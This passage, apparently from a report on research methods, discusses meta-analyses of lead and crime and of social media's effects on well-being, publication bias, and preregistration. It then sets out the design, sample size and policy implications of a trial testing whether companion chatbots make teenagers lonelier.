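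The 2021 range was so wide partly because the researchers had converted partial correlations into elasticities, which required a guess about how much lead and crime varied after adjustment. According to VerBruggen, that range combined 3 to 36% from all the studies with 0 to 5% from the strongest ones. An online appendix from August 2022 repeats the conversion with the newer data and gives a range of 6 to 52% for all studies. The published range of 7 to 28% is more useful, but the large changes between drafts show how much the answer depends on choices that the data do not determine.

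In December 2022, a month after the journal article appeared, Marginal Revolution's *Does reducing lead exposure limit crime?* (2022) still quoted the early version's abstract, with 529 estimates and a share of 0 to 36%. In the post, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that his belief in the hypothesis was weakening. The published abstract states plainly that lead increases crime, though it also rejects lead as the explanation for most of the decline.

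### A review that did not calculate an average

Shaffer, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Lead exposure and antisocial behavior*, used a different method and reached a more favourable conclusion, judging a causal link between lead and antisocial behaviour likely. They screened more than 15,000 papers and reviewed 43 studies of people and 37 of animals. They rated the evidence that lead causes aggression as slight, and the evidence that it causes antisocial disorders and breaches of social norms, including crime, as moderate.

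This is consistent with the meta-analysis. Shaffer and colleagues asked whether lead has an effect, while Higney and colleagues asked how large it is, and a likely cause can still account for only a small part of a national trend. Antisocial behaviour is also a broader outcome than crime. The animal studies add evidence that the meta-analysis lacks, because researchers can give lead to some animals and not to others, which rules out confounding by poverty. But the social behaviour of rats is only indirect evidence about human crimes such as burglary.

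The review's protocol, *Lead exposure and antisocial behavior* (Shaffer, Forsyth and colleagues, 2022), called for a quantitative meta-analysis of the human studies. The researchers dropped it because the studies had measured behaviour in ways too different to compare. This was probably the right decision, and readers can judge it because the original plan is public. But without a common unit, nobody can draw a funnel plot of the 43 studies or estimate how much publication bias has inflated their results.

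### Thousands of ways to analyse the same survey

Selective reporting can mislead even when every study is published. Suppose a survey offers three measures of screen use and ten measures of well-being, and a researcher can choose whether to adjust for each of eight other factors. That makes 3 × 10 × 2⁸, or 7,680, possible analyses. If screens have no effect, 20 independent analyses still have a 64% chance of producing at least one statistically significant result. Analyses of the same survey overlap, so the chance is lower, but a researcher who tries enough of them will often find a significant result.

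Amy Orben, who now helps lead the Bradford trial, and the psychologist Andrew Przybylski addressed this with a specification curve analysis, which runs all the reasonable analyses and displays every result. *Screens Might Be as Bad for Mental Health as … Potatoes* reports that they ran about 20,000 analyses of a British survey and 41,338 of two American ones. In *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her thesis, Orben reports that the three surveys covered 355,358 people. Adolescents who used digital technology more tended to have lower well-being, but their use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. She concluded that the effects were probably too small to justify changing policy.

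The analysis protects well against a researcher picking one alarming result out of thousands. Its policy conclusion is weaker, because the share of variation explained is a poor guide to harm across a population. If half of adolescents were heavy users and the whole association were causal, explaining 0.4% of the variation would correspond to a harm of about 0.13 standard deviations for each heavy user, which is more than Braghieri and colleagues estimated for Facebook's arrival at colleges.

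The result also depends on which analyses count as reasonable. *Specification Curve Analysis Shows That Social Media Use is Linked to Poor* (2022) reports a second analysis of the same surveys. With the original settings, the researchers reproduced the original median associations, which were between −0.01 and −0.04. They then separated social media from television and other screens, separated girls from boys, gave each scale equal weight and stopped adjusting for factors that might be effects of social media. With these changes, the median associations for girls' social media use were between −0.11 and −0.24.

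At least one of these changes is clearly an improvement. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* explains that researchers who run every possible analysis should still decide which variables are confounders and which are mediators, and adjust only for the confounders. Otherwise thousands of the analyses will adjust for mediators, the same mistake as adjusting for school completion in studies of lead and crime. Analysing girls and social media separately is also sensible, but there may be many such subgroups, and choosing one after others have analysed the data raises the same suspicion as choosing one result. Neither version of the analysis can show whether social media makes girls unhappy or unhappy girls use it more.

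### Twenty-seven experiments on social media

Such disputes also arise when all the studies are experiments. In 2024, Christopher Ferguson, one of Haidt's critics, pooled 27 social media experiments, most of which asked people to reduce or stop their use. According to Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, he concluded that the average effects were no different from zero and that this undermined Haidt and Twenge's causal claims.

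In *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* and later posts on After Babel, Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch alleged that Ferguson had recorded some effect sizes and sample sizes wrongly and had been inconsistent about which studies to include. Their most interesting objection is that the length of the break matters. Someone who gives up social media for two days may feel worse because she misses it, while someone who gives it up for a month may feel better.

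An average can hide opposite effects in short and long experiments. Suppose 10 short experiments each lowered well-being by 0.17 SD and 17 longer ones each raised it by 0.10 SD. The simple average over all 27 would be zero, even though well-being changed in every experiment.

In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed Ferguson's data by length of intervention. Interventions of less than a week worsened mental health by 0.17 SD, but the researchers concluded from the longer ones that reducing social media use is beneficial. Matthew Jané objected in *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this* that the reanalysis used incorrect data and split intervention length, a continuous quantity, into artificial categories. He had already criticised Rausch and Haidt's statistics in *A Statistical Interrogation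 of “The Case for Causality, Part 1”* (2024).

The idea that people feel worse before they feel better is plausible, but already public data are a poor test of it because anyone can try several cut-offs and keep the one that supports their view. Neither side can learn much more from these 27 experiments. The trial by Allcott and colleagues, with almost 20,000 Facebook users, is better evidence. It found a small improvement of 0.06 SD after six weeks.

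### What pooled results can show about AI

In the 14 trials that Contractor and Reyes reviewed, access to AI raised test scores by an average of 0.19 SD, which is the best pooled figure so far for AI and learning. Publication bias could account for a good part of this gain. A trial with 200 students has a standard error of about 0.14 SD, so the measured gain has to be at least 0.28 SD to reach statistical significance. If the true gain were 0.10 SD, and researchers published every significant gain but only 15% of their other results, the average published gain would be 0.19 SD.

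Nobody knows whether researchers have been that selective, and larger trials would leave less room for bias. A funnel plot of 14 trials would not settle the question. Small trials are more likely to test a specially designed tutor in one classroom with an enthusiastic teacher, which may really work better than giving thousands of students an ordinary chatbot. That difference would make the plot lopsided even if every trial had been published.

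Publication bias can favour findings of benefit as well as harm. A company that sells an AI tutor has little reason to publicise a trial in which the tutor failed, while a newspaper may prefer to cover a study which found that ChatGPT makes people less intelligent. *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance* argues that if only significant results about social media are published, readers will conclude that it is either good or bad for people, when it may make no difference.

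If journals published striking benefits and striking harms equally readily, the standard test would miss the bias. Suppose that chatbots had no effect on loneliness and that each trial had a standard error of 0.15 SD. The published benefits would average 0.35 SD, and so would the published harms. The funnel plot would be symmetrical, with a gap in the middle where the unremarkable results should be. The overall average would correctly be zero, but readers would see large, contradictory effects and might spend years trying to explain them.

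Pooling makes even less sense for the four trials of chatbots and loneliness described earlier, because each made a different comparison, such as warm chatbots with cold ones or Replika with word games. An average of the four differences would not measure the effect of any particular comparison. Even if every trial compared a chatbot with no chatbot, the average would depend on how many trials put the control group on a waiting list and how many let them see their friends. Researchers will have to agree on the same few comparisons and loneliness scales before anyone can usefully pool such trials.

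### Deciding before the results are known

Researchers can prevent much of this bias by preregistering a study, which means publishing a dated plan before they see the data. The plan should name the main outcome, the number of participants, the reasons for excluding anyone and the exact analysis. Researchers can still explore the data afterwards, but readers can tell which results the researchers predicted and which they found by searching.

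A register also reveals studies that are never published. The Bradford trial's entry names anxiety as the main outcome. If the researchers found no effect on anxiety and wrote only about sleep, anyone could notice the change. If they published nothing, a later meta-analysis could at least count the trial as missing instead of trying to infer its existence from the shape of a funnel plot.

A preregistered study can still go unpublished if its result is dull. Some journals therefore offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess the question and the methods before the researchers collect any data. If the plan is good enough, the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan. Registered reports would remove the threshold of 1.96 standard errors in the example at the start of this section. The results of small studies would still scatter,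 but equally on both sides of the true effect, so a simple average would be right.

This approach is harder to apply to AI than to most subjects. Reviewing a plan can take months, and a company may replace the chatbot in that time, so the plan has to specify what the researchers will do if the model changes. When a study uses existing company logs or surveys, outsiders cannot easily check that nobody looked at the data before writing the plan. One safeguard is for the company or survey organisation to release the outcomes only after the researchers have lodged their plan.

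Preregistration also does not remove confounding. If researchers preregister a one-off survey of chatbot use and loneliness, readers can trust that they reported the association they planned to test, but that association may exist only because lonely people turn to chatbots.

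## Designing a study that could detect the harm

No study so far can show whether a year of access to a companion chatbot changes how lonely 16- to 18-year-olds are, or how much time they spend with other people in person. The trials of chatbots and loneliness lasted a few weeks, while the year-long survey of Character.AI users did not assign anyone at random and lost 63% of its participants. Researchers could design a study to find out, but they would need thousands of teenagers and the help of at least one AI company.

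### The trial researchers would run if they could

Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, advise researchers to first describe the randomised trial that would answer their question, even if nobody could run it. The description covers who can take part, which courses of action the trial compares, how it assigns people to them, when follow-up starts and ends, the outcome, the effect of interest and the analysis. Researchers who have only existing records then imitate this "target trial" as closely as the records allow, which is called target trial emulation.

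Writing all this down helps prevent common mistakes, such as comparing people who already use something with people who never have. Hernán and Robins suggest that this comparison is partly why early studies of hormone therapy after menopause missed a rise in heart disease soon after women began treatment. Many of the women most at risk may already have dropped out of the group of current users. The same could happen with chatbots. Of the 439 people who answered the second survey by Zhang and colleagues, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. If some stopped because it made them miserable, a study of current users would leave out the people it had harmed most. Researchers should therefore recruit teenagers who do not yet use a companion chatbot and follow them from the day of assignment.

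Moreno-Betancur, Wijesuriya and Carlin (2026), in *The Ideal Trial*, warn that a target trial fitted too closely to the available data may answer a different question from the one that matters. They recommend also describing an ideal trial, with a representative sample, perfect compliance, no missing data and no measurement error, to make every shortcoming of the real study visible. The table applies this approach to companion chatbots.

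| Part of the plan | Ideal trial | Closest feasible trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | A random sample of all 16- to 18-year-olds who have not used a companion chatbot in the past six months | Volunteers of the same age who use one company's AI assistant but have not used a companion in the past six months |
| Comparison | A year with a companion chatbot, or a year without one | A year with a companion feature added to the assistant, or a year with the same assistant without it |
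| Assignment | Random | Random, but participants know their group |
| Follow-up | 12 months from assignment, with no drop-out | 12 months from assignment, with some drop-out |
| Outcomes | Loneliness and in-person contact, measured without error | A loneliness questionnaire and a record of in-person contact every three months |
| Effect of interest | Having a companion compared with not having one | Being given access, and separately the effect of using it |
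| Analysis | A comparison of the two averages | The same, adjusted for answers at the start and for drop-out |

The biggest compromise is in the comparison group, because teenagers without the companion feature can still confide in the ordinary assistant or download another company's companion. The feasible trial would therefore measure what the feature adds to the AI that teenagers already have, which is probably less than the effect of having an AI companion instead of none.

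### What would count as harm

Before they recruit anyone, the researchers should decide the smallest harm the study must be able to detect. A reasonable threshold is a rise in loneliness of 0.05 SD after a year. This is half the 0.10 SD difference that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI assistants for two weeks, but it is not trivial. If 20% of teenagers would otherwise count as lonely, a shift of 0.05 SD would raise the share to 21.4%, or 14,000 more lonely teenagers for every million with access.

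The result would count as harm if the whole 95% range for the effect on loneliness were above zero. If the whole range were below 0.05 SD, the study would have ruled out a harm of that size. Any other result would be inconclusive. With the sample size calculated below, the range would extend about 0.035 SD on either side of the estimate. If the chatbot had no effect, the study would have an 80% chance of ruling out a harm of 0.05 SD.

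In-person contact needs its own rule, because less contact without more loneliness might mean that teenagers had stopped seeing people whose company they did not enjoy, or that the loneliness had yet to appear. The researchers could treat this result as a reason to follow participants for longer, but not as proof of harm.

A one-year study is a compromise between the length researchers need and the length they can afford. Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, whereas hours of daily use made no difference. This hints that effects build up slowly, although the researchers did not randomly assign how long people had used ChatGPT.

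### How many teenagers the study needs

The usual formula for comparing two equal groups is

*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

where *n* is the number of people in each group and *d* is the smallest effect the study should detect, in standard deviations. The value of *z*₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance threshold, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for a statistical power of 80%. With *d* at 0.05, this gives 2 × 2.8² / 0.0025, or about 6,300 people per group. For an effect of 0.10 SD, about 1,600 would be enough, because halving the effect quadruples the number required.

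If researchers randomise whole schools to capture interference between friends, they need more people. Pupils at the same school share teachers, friends and local troubles, so each additional pupil adds less information than a stranger would. The number required grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of pupils per school and *ρ* is the intra-school correlation, the share of variation in loneliness that lies between schools. With 200 pupils per school and *ρ* at 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.02, or about 5, so each group needs about 31,000 pupils in 157 schools. A school of 200 provides only as much information as 40 unrelated teenagers. Surveying 100 pupils in each of 188 schools would give the same precision with about 19,000 pupils per group, so adding schools is usually better than adding pupils.

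By the same formula, the Bradford trial of social media limits could detect an effect as small as about 0.16 SD. This assumes that the trial reaches its target of 4,500 pupils, as listed in the ISRCTN registry, in about 33 year groups, with a correlation of 0.02 between pupils in the same year group. Comparing year groups in the same school and adjusting for earlier anxiety should allow it to detect smaller effects, but it would still probably miss one of 0.05 SD.

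Weak compliance increases the numbers even more. If researchers merely invite people to use a chatbot, some will ignore the invitation and others would have used it anyway. Let *c* be the share using the chatbot in the invited group minus the share using it in the other group. The difference in average loneliness between the groups is then only *c* × *d*, so

*n* with weak compliance = *n* / *c*²

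If an invitation raises use by 20 percentage points, an effect of 0.05 SD on users becomes a difference of 0.01 SD between the invited and uninvited groups. Detecting that difference takes 25 times as many people (1 / 0.2²) as detecting one of 0.05 SD.

| Plan for detecting an effect of 0.05 SD | Multiplier | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of individuals, everyone complies | 1 | 6,300 |
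| The same, with 20% drop-out | 1.25 | 7,800 |
| The same, with 63% drop-out, as among Character.AI users | 2.7 | 17,000 |
| Random assignment of schools with 200 pupils each | 5 | 31,000 |
| Individual invitations that change use by 20 points | 25 | 157,000 |
| Invitations to whole schools that change use by 20 points | 125 | 780,000 |

The figures for drop-out allow only for the loss of numbers, not for the bias that drop-out can cause.

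### Four ways to vary who uses what

Researchers who can't run the ideal trial have four main options.

| Design | Cost | Time | Ethics | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a feature to regions in random order | Low for the company, high for surveys | 1–2 years | Nobody loses a product, but individuals may not have consented | Too few regions |
| Keep a random group on an older version | Low for the company, moderate for surveys | 1–2 years or more | The older version may lack safety improvements | Compares versions, not use with non-use |
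| Randomly encourage people to start or stop | High if researchers pay them | About 2 years | Participants consent, but stopping may distress them | Small changes in use |
| Link records of use to school or health registers | Low per person | Months if the records exist, otherwise years | Exposes sensitive data | Confounding |

A regional release would capture most of the spillover between friends, but the small number of regions would limit its precision. Suppose 20 regions receive a companion feature immediately, 20 wait a year, and 0.5% of the variation in loneliness lies between regions. Even if researchers surveyed every teenager in all 40, the smallest effect they could reliably detect would be about 0.06 standard deviations. Teenagers in the waiting regions could also use a rival product.

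Technology companies already keep randomly chosen groups of users, called holdouts or holdbacks, on older versions of their products. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Aridor, Chou and colleagues describe a 60-day holdout experiment at Netflix in 2025 with 8,559,252 subscribers. The control group kept the recommendation system as it was at the start, while the other group received every improvement. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes a long experiment with about 1.3 million users on the search function of WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. Because such tests are costly, this was one of only two run on a single feature during the period studied.

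Experts from 15 online platforms compared their experience in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). Most of their experiments last between three days and three months, but some have continued for years. In one, Facebook chose a random group of users and removed some of the rules that demote clickbait and other low-quality posts in their feeds. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, a music service, the effects of changing the number of adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

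The experts thought that complete reversals like Facebook's were rare. At Netflix, results after two weeks and after two months would have led to the same decision in 95% of 200 tests. But Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that little systematic public evidence exists on this, and two months is still short for a harm that might take years. These experiments also mainly measured what matters to the companies, such as activity and revenue, and a chatbot that makes people lonelier might well keep them active. Companies can already assign users at random and keep the groups apart for a year, so they would mainly need to add a well-run survey of loneliness.

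Paying people to change their behaviour produces a much larger difference in use than asking them to. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 81% of those who finished the two-week ban complied fully. If researchers could maintain an 81-point difference in use for a year, they would need only about 1.5 times the basic number, or 9,600 people per group. But paying one group at the trial's rate of $40 a week would cost about $20 million, and the results would apply only to people willing to give up AI for that price.

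Linking records is cheapest when the records already exist, and target trial emulation is most useful with this kind of data. Each month, researchers could identify teenagers who had not yet used an AI companion and compare those who started that month with those who did not. A girl who started in March would count as a non-starter in January and February and as a starter in March. Hernán and Robins call these nested trials, and they use more of the data than a design that picks a single starting date for each person.

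Target trial emulation fixes problems with timing but not confounding. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, argues that the word "emulation" overstates what the method can do, because records cannot reproduce random assignment. Pandora's experiment supports that caution. When researchers analysed its data with several methods that did not rely on the random assignment, the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. School and health registers also rarely record loneliness, so they are better suited to studying later outcomes such as exam results and diagnoses.

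A holdout of individual volunteers is the best choice for this question because it keeps the random assignment, needs the fewest people and takes nothing away from anyone. It would miss most of the harm to friends who do not use the chatbot, so a second study would have to randomise schools. If volunteers agreed to let researchers link their records, the study could follow them for a decade at little extra cost, although the comparison would weaken once everyone had access.

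Born in Bradford lists a grant of £1.2 million over two years for the Bradford trial, or about £270 for each of the 4,500 pupils. As a rough estimate at the same rate, a holdout with 7,800 people per group would cost about £4 million, and a study that randomised schools would cost about £17 million.

If a company is about to release a companion feature that might harm teenagers, delaying it for a random half of users exposes fewer teenagers than releasing it to everyone. This does not justify the study if the company would not otherwise offer the feature to people under 18. Character.AI, for example, no longer offers them open-ended chats. In either case, an independent committee should monitor cases of self-harm during the year and be able to stop the study.

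### When the chatbot changes or the control group finds another

Kirk and colleagues kept their chatbot the same throughout their trial by using a model whose weights anyone can download, so no company could replace it. This worked for four weeks. Over a year, a frozen chatbot would fall behind newer ones, and participants might switch.

Alternatively, the company can keep updating the product during the study, as Netflix did. The study then measures the effect of a year with a changing chatbot, which is what real users experience, but researchers can't tell which version caused the effect. To find out, the company could delay each major update for a random half of the people with access.

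Some of the control group will also start using a companion during the study. If 90% of the first group use one and 30% of the control group do, *c* is 0.6 and the study needs 2.8 times as many people, or about 17,000 per group. If 60% of the control group use one, it needs about 70,000 per group. The researchers should therefore base the sample size on the adoption they expect by the end of the year, not the level at the start.

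Researchers should not remove teenagers in the control group who start using an AI companion, or move them to the other group. Those teenagers may have started because they were lonely, so either step would reintroduce the confounding that random assignment removed. The main analysis should compare everyone by their original group, which is called an intention-to-treat analysis. Dividing the difference in average outcomes between the groups by *c*, the difference in the share of teenagers who used a companion, then estimates the effect on those whose use was changed by their assignment. This method uses the assigned group as an instrumental variable.

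All this requires a record of what both groups use. The browser extension in the trial by Zhao and colleagues checked each participant's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, including those from other devices, but it could not detect conversations with other companies' chatbots on a phone. A phone app that records use in both groups, like the one in Bradford, would cover more products.

### Checks to build in from the start

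Measuring loneliness and contact before assignment makes the study more precise. If the correlation between a teenager's loneliness at the start and a year later is *r*, adjusting for the first measurement multiplies the required number of participants by 1 − *r*². If *r* is 0.6, the study needs about 4,000 people per group instead of 6,300. Repeated questionnaires also help. Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, but using five surveys gave them about the same precision as giving a single questionnaire to nearly 1,000 people per group. Part of that gain depends on their statistical model correctly describing how people's answers vary over time.

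Researchers should also check that the random assignment worked. In the WeChat experiment, one group had 667,206 users and the other had 665,830. Chance could easily produce that gap, but a much larger one would have suggested that the software was losing users from one group.

A falsification test could use an outcome that the chatbot cannot affect, such as the death of a grandparent during the year. If such deaths are more common among teenagers with access, the groups differ for a reason other than the chatbot, such as who dropped out. The test matters even more in studies without random assignment, because a teenager whose grandmother is already ill may start using a companion for comfort. Sports injuries would be a bad choice, because teenagers who stay home to chat are less likely to break an ankle.

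Loneliness is a feeling, so researchers have to ask about it, but they can check reports of in-person contact in other ways. With consent, participants' phones could record how often they are near one another, and schools could supply attendance records for clubs and teams. If teenagers with access report seeing their friends less but these measures do not change, they may be describing their lives differently. Interviewers should not know which group a participant is in. The researchers should preregister the whole plan, including the rule for deciding whether harm occurred.

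### Acting before the results arrive

Such a study would probably take about three years from funding to publication, and governments may not want to wait. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three American reports on social media and teenagers' mental health. The reports drew on similar kinds of research but shared less than 1% of their sources. The US Surgeon General's office recommended further limits on children's access, while the National Academies cautioned against measures for the whole population. The two bodies also placed the burden of proof differently. The Surgeon General's office found too little evidence that social media was safe enough, which is compatible with the National Academies' finding that there was too little evidence that it had changed adolescents' health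 across the population.

Acting early matters mainly because some damage is permanent. Removing lead from petrol protected later children but did not restore the abilities of those who had already breathed it in. If companion chatbots stop some teenagers from learning how to make friends, a study that reports in 2030 may come too late to help them.

The main reason to wait is that the alarm may be false. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics claimed that governments had regulated a harmless product or activity. They found that only four were false alarms, including the American response to swine flu in 1976, which led to some deaths and diverted resources from other health risks. About a third of the cases involved real dangers, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain. They concluded that fear of false alarms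 should not prevent precautionary action.

Their figures do not fully support that conclusion. The 88 cases came from critics of regulation, not a random sample of precautionary measures, so four out of 88 is not the rate at which precaution goes wrong. Some of the uncertain cases may still turn out to be false alarms. Hansen and Tickner also excluded scares that led to no regulation, such as the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, even though such scares can do harm by changing parents' choices for their children.

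How much evidence a government needs depends on what it plans to do. Let *p* be the probability that companion chatbots are harmful, *H* the harm that a measure would prevent if they are, and *C* the cost of the measure if they are not. Acting is worthwhile on average when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If chatbots might relieve as much loneliness as they might cause, a ban has *C* equal to *H*, and the government should be more than 50% sure of harm before imposing one. A measure whose downside is a tenth as large as the harm it would prevent, such as switching companion features off at night by default, is justified once the government is about 9% sure. Nobody knows these values precisely, but under the formula, measures that have small downsides and are easy to reverse need less evidence than bans.

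Amy Orben, who helps lead the Bradford trial, and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University want researchers to test remedies while they are still gathering evidence of harm. As the University of Cambridge describes their proposal, panels of experts or affected people would set the "minimum viable evidence" needed to begin such tests, and would require less of it when a company obstructs independent research. This gives companies a reason to cooperate. A lower threshold will also produce more false alarms, but these do little harm if the first step is a trial of a safer design instead of a national rule.

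Governments can also introduce policies in ways that produce evidence. Britain's prime minister announced a social media ban for under-16s on 15 June 2026, almost three months before the Bradford trial could enrol its first pupil. *Social media restriction pilots* describes a small study for the government that tried time limits, night-time curfews and the removal of apps, but the researchers did not design it to establish cause and effect. If the government introduced the ban in randomly chosen regions a year before the rest, researchers could compare the two groups. With so few regions, they would probably miss an effect of 0.05 SD, but they could detect a large benefit or a large unintended harm, provided the ban changed how much teenagers used social media.
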